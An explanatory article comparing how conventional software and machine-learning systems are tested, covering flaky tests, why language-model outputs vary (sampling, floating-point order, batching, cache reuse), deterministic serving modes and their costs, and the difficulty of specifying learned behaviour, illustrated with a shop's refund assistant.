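# Testing, uncertainty and failure in conventional software and in machine-learning systems

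## How conventional software is tested, and what changes when behaviour is learned

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. Its standard methods were developed for programs that people write as explicit rules. For such a program, someone can usually say in advance what the right result is, and a program that passes a test will pass it again unless someone changes the program. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. An AI assistant that answers customers' messages may pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon even though nobody has changed it, and there may be no line of code to correct. Engineers still test such systems, often with the same tools, but passing a test is weaker evidence that the system works than it is for conventional software.

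### A refund rule written as code

Take a shop that refunds purchases within 30 days. That sentence is nearly a specification, a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to tell right behaviour from wrong. It leaves open whether day 30 itself counts, and whose midnight ends the day. Suppose the shop decides that day 30 counts and that days run by the calendar at head office. A programmer can then write the rule in two lines:

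```
def refund_allowed(purchase_date, request_date):
    return (request_date - purchase_date).days <= 30
```

A unit test checks one small piece of a program by itself. One test might give the refund function a purchase on 1 March and a request on 31 March, which is day 30, and check that it returns yes. A second would change the request date to 1 April and check that it returns no. These stored answers are the test oracle, the general name for whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct. A rule, a person or another program can also serve as the oracle, but for the refund function a stored answer is enough and takes almost no effort.

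The tests become useful later, when somebody changes the program. Suppose the shop gives members 60 days, and the programmer who adds the exception types `<` where the old line had `<=`. The program now refuses ordinary customers on day 30. This is a regression, a behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it, and a team that reruns its old tests after every change will catch it within seconds. The programmer can then debug it quickly by repeating the failing test, following the calculation to the comparison, restoring the missing `=` and running all the tests again. This process assumes that a regression test either always passes or always fails on unchanged code with the same configuration, as Ziftci and Cavalcanti state in *De-Flake Your Tests*, a paper from Google.

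### Failures that look like chance

The mistyped comparison is a systematic fault, a defect of design that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, without anything having worn out. The failures look random to the staff who handle complaints because customers write in at unpredictable times. If 2% of requests arrive on day 30, then 2% of customers get a wrong answer, scattered through the year, and a manager could reasonably speak of a 2% failure rate. Once somebody notices the pattern, one edit reduces the rate to zero.

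Some of the chance does lie in the machine. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, but large programs often fall short of that in practice because the starting state includes things nobody controls. When parts of a program run at once, the order in which they finish can depend on how busy the computer is (programmers call the resulting errors race conditions). Networks drop messages, and clocks differ. Tests that depend on such things are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code.

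Flaky tests are common. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness. In a typical project there, with around a thousand tests, about 15 could be expected to fail at each release for no good reason. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail that Google's system observed involved a flaky test, and engineers learned to ignore failures, including some real ones. In one week, engineers at Google found flakiness in 14% of large tests but only 0.5% of small ones.

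The Google figures are old, but the problem does not seem to have gone away. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, followed OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud programs, for a year from June 2023. They counted 29,911 builds that failed even though the same code succeeded on another attempt. Flakiness that spread across projects affected about 55% of them.

Most flaky tests turn out to have ordinary causes when someone investigates. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) sorted 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP HANA, a commercial database, by cause. Three language models did most of the labelling, so the counts are approximate. Concurrency problems, which arise between parts of a program that run at the same time, accounted for 130 reports, time limits for 87, and careless use of randomness in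 tests for 4. One test was written to expect rows in a fixed order, although the database returned them in no particular order, and the repair removed that expectation. In 36 cases the fault was in the database itself, so a team that reran the test until it passed would have missed a real bug. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests they studied belonged to clusters that failed together from shared causes. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests, so one repair can fix several tests.

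### The same rule applied by a language model

Now suppose the shop lets customers write in their own words, and someone writes, "I got these boots for my daughter on the 3rd and the sole has split, can I have my money back?" The two-line function cannot read this, so the shop uses an AI assistant that can and gives it a written instruction to refund purchases within 30 days.

The assistant's core is a language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each choice, the network uses a very large set of numbers called weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Instead of developers setting the weights by hand, a training procedure starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network better predicts the text in its training examples. Later rounds of training adjust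 the weights further so that the model better follows instructions. If the shop also lets the model look up orders and send money, the assistant is an agent, meaning that it works in steps and acts on other systems.

Anyone at the shop can still read the 30-day rule in plain English, but the steps the assistant takes from that rule to a decision about the boots can't be read in the same way. It has to work out which month "the 3rd" belongs to, count the days, and determine whether a split sole falls under some other policy, and no programmer wrote instructions for any of these steps.

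### Four properties under one word

Engineers tend to call such an assistant "non-deterministic". The word covers four properties that a system can have independently, and each makes a different inference from a test unreliable.

A language model can produce different output from the same input, because the software around it usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. The same message may get a refund on one attempt and a refusal on the next, so a single run shows only one possible result. Many conventional programs also vary on purpose, such as a card game that shuffles the deck, and this isn't a fault. Engineers can remove most of the variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random each choice is, to zero. Some remains because of how the hardware does arithmetic. Consistent output can still be wrong, and an assistant that misreads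 "the 3rd" at temperature zero will probably keep misreading it.

Another problem with learned systems is that nobody wrote their behaviour down. A spam filter with fixed weights can be deterministic and still have this problem. Testers of conventional software read the program to choose their cases. The refund function has one comparison, so they test the days on either side of 30 and skip most others. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. A learned system runs much the same code whatever the customer writes, so full coverage shows very little about how it handles refunds. Often testers have no full specification to work from either.

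A rate of correctness describes a whole set of requests. Suppose the assistant handles 970 of 1,000 different messages correctly. With the temperature at zero and all other variation removed, its 30 failures would be as repeatable as the day-30 bug, and in that sense systematic. But "purchases made exactly 30 days ago" describes every failure of the faulty function, and nobody has an equally short description of the messages the assistant gets wrong. Fixing the 30 known cases may leave the failure rate on new messages about the same.

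Learned systems can also be sensitive to small changes in input. A test of the refund function on day 12 is good evidence about day 13, because both dates go through the same comparison and get the same result. But a learned system's reply to a customer can change if the customer leaves off a question mark or writes "boots" without a capital at the start of a sentence, though neither matters to the refund. Conventional programs can also change their answers abruptly, as the refund function does between day 30 and day 31, but there the programmer chose the cutoff.

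So a tester who fixes the temperature to deal with varying output, and then reports that the system is deterministic, has addressed only one of the four problems.

### What engineers report

Some of the most detailed evidence on how this changes daily work comes from a study at Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes software for autonomous driving. For *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems*, Berglund, Grube and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine employees and examined eight test cases and six internal discussions. They identified 14 factors that affect test maintenance, the work of keeping tests in step with a changing system. Nine apply to any software, including poor communication between teams and tests that are hard to understand. The other five concern machine learning: the training data, non-determinism, the difficulty of explaining what a model does, the enormous range of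 possible inputs, and the difficulty of testing a part by itself when it needs the model to work.

In a typical case, a test checks that the car requests emergency braking 20 seconds into a recorded scene. One team then retrains the object-detection model, and the request comes a fraction of a second earlier. The car still meets its requirements, but the test fails, and people from two teams have to work out whether there is a fault or the oracle was too exact. The usual remedy was to allow a tolerance, say 200 milliseconds either way, but choosing one proved hard. Seven of the eight tests had a tolerance, and the study's counts add up to 56 updates to those tests, 41 of which changed the tolerance. The one test whose tolerance never changed took its limits from precise satellite-positioning data that the company had recorded in a real car. This is encouraging, though the test was only five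 months old.

Widening a tolerance also risks letting a real fault through. A better average does not rule out faults either. As one Zenseact employee warned, "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence."

The interviewees saw more flaky test behaviour with machine learning, but they attributed it to variation in the system under test, not to the tests themselves. The standard remedy for flakiness is to rerun the test. Google, for example, let engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. This is a sensible way to ignore a bad network connection, but it can also hide errors the shop needs to know about. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses one eligible customer in ten, and the attempts are independent, the test will report a failure only once in a thousand tries.

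Engineers who build on language models have improvised their tests. Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, interviewed 26 of them about adding AI assistants to products. One ran each test ten times and counted it as passed if seven runs succeeded, according to ZenML's digest of the study, *Building product copilots engineering challenges and best practices*. Repeating tests is sound, but whether seven out of ten is good enough depends on what happens in the other three runs, and it would be a poor standard for handling refunds. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study at Microsoft based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, found that checks around the model were already widely used, but only some teams had automated their tests from end to end.

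The broadest study of agents in use is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or pilot use. Asked for their main challenge, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17% chose compliance. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs. Fifteen of the 20 case-study teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. The time needed to build one helps explain this. One team spent months creating about 40 scenarios and another six months reaching about 100.

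Three of the teams had regression tests from the systems that their agents replaced or joined. They tried to fit the agents into the same automated pipeline but had not found a way to adapt the tests, partly because the agents' outputs varied and partly because those outputs were hard to check automatically. Teams that build coding agents had an easier time because they could check code quickly with a compiler and a test suite. A newer model could also cause regressions in a working agent, so some teams kept the old model running alongside it.

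Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks. Their fieldwork ended in November 2025, so both the percentages and the models have probably changed since. The testing problem seems to have changed less. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (August 2026) still compares agent tests to flaky tests and finds that current tools offer little support for replaying the random elements of a failed run.

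### Whether intuitions about bugs carry over

Boyd Kane argued in 2025 that what the public has learned about software bugs misleads people about AI. People know that bugs can do serious harm, but also that someone with enough time and money can find and fix a bug, and that it then stays fixed. Kane accepts all this for ordinary programs. A language model's bad behaviour, however, comes mostly from its training data, and one popular training set runs to 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read. Nobody can trace a given mistake to particular documents. Developers can retrain the model until the behaviour disappears on the prompts they try, but another prompt may bring it back. An earlier essay, *AI is not software* (2024), went further and argued that the word "software" itself confuses the debate.

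The fairest objection to this contrast is that it makes ordinary software look tidier than it is. Programs can be unreadable, other programs can generate their code, and people need not write the data that controls them. Kane concedes that the claims about ordinary software break down for parallel and distributed systems, and that a model would, technically, respond in the same way to exactly the same prompt. The flaky-test figures also support the objection. If one in seven of a company's tests sometimes fails for no visible reason, its testing is not deterministic.

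This rules out a clean line between predictable code and unpredictable AI, but it does much less to weaken Kane's point about repair. All 559 SAP HANA reports had an entry for the root cause. The sample contained only problems that engineers had already solved, but it shows that solving one normally involves finding the cause and changing it. The programmer who restores the missing character in the refund function knows that the change affects only ordinary customers on day 30. If the assistant turns away a customer on day 30, the shop can reword its instruction and try the message again, but it can only find out by testing whether the new wording has also changed the answer to the customer with the boots.

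## Why the same input can give different outputs

An assistant's answer can also change when the wording of the message stays the same. Suppose the shop's assistant receives the message about the boots twice, once in a test on a quiet morning and once during the evening rush. In the morning it looks up the order, and in the evening it passes the case to a member of staff. The difference could have arisen at several points inside the service, some of which engineers can control more easily than others.

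### How the software chooses a token

Before the model receives the customer's message, the surrounding software adds the shop's instruction, the earlier conversation, a list of tools and often the date and the order record. If any of these changed between morning and evening, the model received a different input, even though the customer typed the same words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, advises engineers to keep all of this fixed before they treat a second run as a repeat. Outputs can also differ when the whole input is identical, which is harder to explain.

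The probabilities that the model assigns to tokens begin as raw scores. Hydari and Iqbal work through a refund agent with only four candidates for the next token. (Each candidate is a whole action here, though a real model would spell it out in several tokens.) The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which z is a token's score and T is the temperature:

```
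probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to staff | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At temperature 1, the software chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates if the number is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. An agent with these scores would therefore escalate about one such request in five. After choosing a token, the software adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

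The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A service that samples can therefore repeat its output exactly if the scores are also the same. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CoRun* with a serving system that keeps the scores fixed. They ran 32 prompts on each of three large models at temperature 0.6, first one at a time and then all together. With the same seed, every token and its probability matched, although the answers were at most eight tokens long.

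At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Some services don't let users choose temperature zero. Claude Opus 5 rejects a temperature setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), and *Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports the same of two of the five vendors' models it compared. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a developer sends a temperature to a reasoning model. It also found that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it, so a tester who asks for temperature zero gets no warning that the model is still sampling.

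### Why the order of addition matters

Even where the setting works, the same message can get different replies because the scores themselves can change slightly. Each score comes from very long sums, and a computer can get a different result for a sum depending on the order in which it adds the numbers.

Computers hold these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits together with an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest of 1,253.4. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a widely discussed analysis from an AI company, gives a more extreme case in the programming language Python:

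```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20     # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)     # gives 0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The numbers Python can store near that size are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 doesn't change it, and subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. The lab also added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in thousands of random orders and got 102 different results, all of them tiny.

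Servers can add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are most efficient when they handle many requests at once, so the server groups requests into a batch. The size of the batch changes as requests arrive and finish. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If a customer's request is alone, the chip splits the sum so that both processors have something to do, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work without splitting, so one processor adds the customer's numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders can round differently, so the same numbers can give different sums.

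### The Feynman experiment

GPUs can add numbers in an order that depends on which processor finishes first, but the calculations that produce a language model's text hardly ever do. Many engineers had blamed this kind of race condition for the variation in outputs, an explanation Thinking Machines Lab rejected. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit every time. When it computed one row by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed, and repeating the procedure gives the same difference.

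On this account the server is deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would always give the same outputs. A customer still sees variation because the set includes other people's requests. Later measurements are consistent with the lab's account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test sequence alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the model's preferred token never changed between the two solo runs. Race conditions would probably have caused some differences.

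Based on this diagnosis, the lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. It calls such kernels batch-invariant. To test them, it gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

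The variation disappeared when the lab changed the kernels, which is strong evidence that the kernels caused it. The test is weaker evidence of how often a customer would notice, because the lab used only one prompt, which invites a long, open-ended answer, and both birthplaces are correct. A short refund decision has far fewer points where the outputs could diverge.

### How one token changes the rest

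Rounding can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's highest-scoring token when it ran alone and in a batch of 32, at 32,640 points in ordinary text. The token changed at 62 of them, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In the refund example, the scores for looking up the order and escalating differ by 1.15, far too much for rounding to reverse.

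But a long answer contains many tokens, and if each had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of at least one change. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place between the solo run and the batch. The number format also has a large effect. On one GPU, they counted 320 changed tokens with bfloat16 (a compact 16-bit format), 45 with another 16-bit format, and none with 32-bit numbers, which need roughly twice the memory and computing.

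Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, but after the first difference most had almost no further run of matching tokens. In a chat this may only change the wording, but in an agent the changed token may belong to a tool call, so that the assistant escalates a case it would otherwise have looked up.

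A tester can also miss the problem by chance. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used sequences of exactly 512 tokens, batching did not change the scores at any batch size they tried. When they used 384 tokens and a batch of 8 or 16, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half the steps.

### What a deterministic mode promises

Like batch size, a server's reuse of earlier results can change without the customer knowing. Servers store intermediate results for the opening of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way. Agents depend heavily on this because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks, at temperature zero and with one request on the server at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. For one model, the transcript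 with reuse differed from the transcript without it in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were stored in four bits each instead of sixteen.

An engineer who asks for determinism therefore needs to say what may vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that holds fixed the model and everything in the deployment that can affect its numbers, such as the hardware and the number format. Under this definition, a system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws get the same scores, bit for bit, and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. This must hold whatever other requests the server is handling and whatever it has stored.

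Qin and colleagues used this standard to test vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models, each with a mode meant to make outputs repeatable. They compared the model's full lists of scores while changing the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and whether it reused stored results. They also compared the model's scores at the same position in a text when it was generating the text and when it was only reading it. FA3 and Triton are alternative versions of the code for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

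| Model | Deterministic mode | Batch (of 296) | Prompt cut up (of 90) | Reading or generating (of 384) | Stored results (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
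| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four combinations matched fully on Llama, but none matched fully on Gemma in any of the tests. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to a shortcut in the FA3 code. Gemma limits some of its attention to a window of nearby tokens, and the code uses the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether to apply that limit. A long request from one customer can therefore change the arithmetic for another customer's short request in the same batch.

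These figures overstate how often a customer would see a difference, because two lists of scores can differ in the last digit and still lead to the same token. Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. They also compared other people's software with their own engine, Vosti, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They support that result with a machine-checked proof, but the proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it covers only a single GPU. Even so, the table is a good reason for a team to test a "deterministic" mode on its own model before relying on it.

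### The cost of exact repetition

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they must add numbers in one fixed order, even when another order would be faster for the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own trial, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown on a shared server. With 11 ordinary requests, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second, which they report as a 56% drop. When SGLang processed large sets of requests in deterministic mode, output fell by between 24% and 36%.

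Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then checks those that must be repeatable, using blocks of fixed size to keep the order of addition the same. If a token fails the check, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. CoRun instead fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more output with it than with batch-invariant kernels. The dummy entries waste more computation when the server is nearly empty, so CoRun suits large test runs better than a help desk with few requests. The 56% loss therefore applies to one method under one load, and other methods have already reduced it.

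### What exact repetition is good for

The clearest benefit is in debugging and regression testing, because an engineer who changes one thing can know that any difference came from the change. (Replaying an agent's recorded run also requires saved tool results.)

Exact repetition can also help an auditor. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor can only check whether the stated inputs produce the claimed outputs. Many audits probably don't need an exact match. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recomputed a model provider's outputs with the same random seed to check whether the provider was running the version it advertised. More than 98% of tokens matched despite rounding differences, so 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had reduced the model's weights to four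 bits.

Exact reproducibility is also useful in training, though less obviously. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones, and its weights are adjusted to make those answers more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, and they can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the lab ignored this mismatch. It ran smoothly when the two programs agreed exactly, and also when the lab applied a standard statistical correction instead.

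### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in real models. Lower temperatures made several models' outputs more consistent but had no clear relation to how often they were right. Outputs can also vary and still be correct. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that DeepSeek's R1 model, given the same problem twice, reached the same correct answer by two different derivations.

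An average can hide this variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that, on school mathematics problems, reusing stored results turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A shop that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice such changes, even though a particular customer's refund might have depended on what the server had stored.

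Determinism also does not protect a customer who phrases a request differently, because a reworded message is a different input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured variation at temperature zero with exact repeats and with altered prompts. The share of distinct outputs was about 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model with exact repeats, and rose to 57% and 27% with altered prompts. These are older models, and the measure counts harmless changes of wording in the outputs. But batch-invariant kernels would address only the variation between exact repeats.

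### The case against enforcing determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism does harm because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a team that looks at one fixed answer may miss a correct line of reasoning or a rare dangerous reply. Its main evidence compares the accuracy of 17 models on original and reworded questions across four language tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals when it answered once at temperature zero, and 85% to 91% when it answered ten times at a moderate temperature and the majority decided.

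The experiment compares one answer with a vote among ten, though, so it doesn't test exact repetition. Voting can help whether or not anyone can reproduce the ten answers. A team could also fix ten seeds, sample ten answers on a deterministic server, take the vote and get the same result tomorrow. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by arithmetic, but their experiment treats temperature zero as the purpose of batch-invariant kernels. They also accept that exact repetition is indispensable for debugging and regression testing.

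Their warning about rare replies is sound, and it applies to any team that tests its assistant at temperature zero but uses sampling with customers. The toy refund agent denies 1.9% of requests outright at temperature 1 but none at temperature zero, however often the team repeats the test. Rounding differences would not expose the denials either, because their score is 3.5 below the top score, a gap about 40 times the largest shift that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw in their main test. To find the denials, the team has to sample at the temperature its customers get. If it records the seeds on a deterministic server, it can then reproduce each denial.

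## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

Even when the shop can reproduce a denial, somebody has to decide whether it was wrong. That is easy if the customer asked on day 12. It is harder if the boots were a Christmas present bought in November and the person returning them in January didn't pay for them. The sentence about 30 days doesn't settle this case, and perhaps nobody at the shop has thought about it.

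People use machine learning largely where they can recognise a good answer but can't write a rule that produces it. "We use machine learning precisely because we do not have such specifications," Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*. His example is a program that looks for cancer in medical images. Radiologists can label thousands of images, but nobody can turn their knowledge into a list of conditions on pixels.

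### What stands in for the specification

Developers train a model on examples instead of giving it a rule. Suppose a shop trains a model on 10,000 refund decisions by its staff, and every gift among them was returned within 30 days of purchase. Those decisions fit both a 30-day limit that starts at purchase and one that starts when the gift is unwrapped. The examples don't determine which rule the model will follow when boots bought in November and unwrapped at Christmas are returned in early January.

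Developers also choose a training objective, the number that training is meant to raise or lower. If the objective is agreement with past staff decisions, and staff usually gave in to angry customers on day 31, the assistant will learn to give in too. If the objective is a high customer rating, training will favour paying almost anyone who complains. Neither number reflects whether the shop wants to make exceptions.

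With a language model, the shop can add a prompt, such as a written instruction to give refunds within 30 days of purchase. This looks much more like a specification, but it also leaves gaps. If a parcel is delayed in the post and arrives crushed on day 35, a strict reading of the instruction rules out a refund, even though the shop's owner would probably want to give one.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well language models fill such gaps. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That figure fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about bad weather. The shop's rules for gifts and damaged parcels would also be conditional. When a newer version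 of a model replaced an older one, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated requirements.

The obvious remedy is to state every requirement in the prompt, but models meet a smaller share of requirements when the list is long. The models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt contained one, while GPT-4o met 85.0% when it contained 19. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can probably handle longer lists.

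Better instruction-following won't help where the instructions conflict. AI companies write long documents on how their models should behave, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested such documents with more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It found principles that contradict each other and passages too vague to distinguish a good reply from a poor one. Violations of the written rules were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the twelve tested models disagreed most.

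### Many models fit the same data

Developers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that they kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pointed out that many different models can get nearly the same held-out score. They call a training process underspecified when it could return any of these models. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details like the training seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Unlike the seed for choosing tokens, the training seed takes effect before anyone uses the model.

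Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people in a population of N, S the number who can still catch the disease, β the rate of transmission, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. A standard model gives the daily change in infections as

```
dI/dt = β × I × (S/N) − I/D
```

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. With β = 0.4 and D = 5, the rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 0.25 and D = 20, it is also 0.2, so the two can't be told apart from early case counts. Yet infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early data, their forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting procedure.

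They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. Copies of a stronger classifier, first trained on a much larger collection of images, varied less on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast.

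The effect also appeared in a system designed to find eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on a camera type missing from the training data. In a language task, 100 versions of the model BERT had similar test scores but differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

The copies in these experiments were trained on the same data but failed differently, so misleading data alone can't explain the differences. If doctors have drawn ink around suspicious spots in the training photographs, for example, a model may learn to look for ink, but other models trained on those photographs would probably share the fault.

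The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition system built on a language model, using 460 hours of clear recordings. They trained six versions from the same starting weights, each with a different random seed. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of speech, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version with the best held-out score did worst. For Black speakers in another collection, error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for a single version spanned only 1.76.

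Training on more than twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect but did not remove it. Going over the original recordings three times did not reduce it. In a version with a language model four times as large, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on held-out speech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

Changing the random seed can also change a model's individual decisions while barely changing its average score. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that models differing only in seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test items, although their overall scores varied by less than half a point. The team also found an effect of training-set size that looked statistically sound with one seed but disappeared when they retrained with three others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large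 as the error bar usually quoted.

Larger models may be less arbitrary. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose reducing disagreement directly by correcting local biases and reconciling pairs of equally accurate models. But models that agree about the November boots could still all be wrong about what the shop wants.

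There is less evidence for the largest commercial models, because few people can afford to retrain them six times. In any case, the shop sees only the one model its provider released, and a model that scores well on ordinary refund requests could still treat gifts in any of several ways.

### Kästner's comparison with requirements

Kästner argues that because a learned model lacks a specification, judging it is a matter of validation rather than verification. Software engineers verify a program by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it meets the customer's need. For example, a function that returns the next date in the ordinary calendar may meet its specification and still be useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar.

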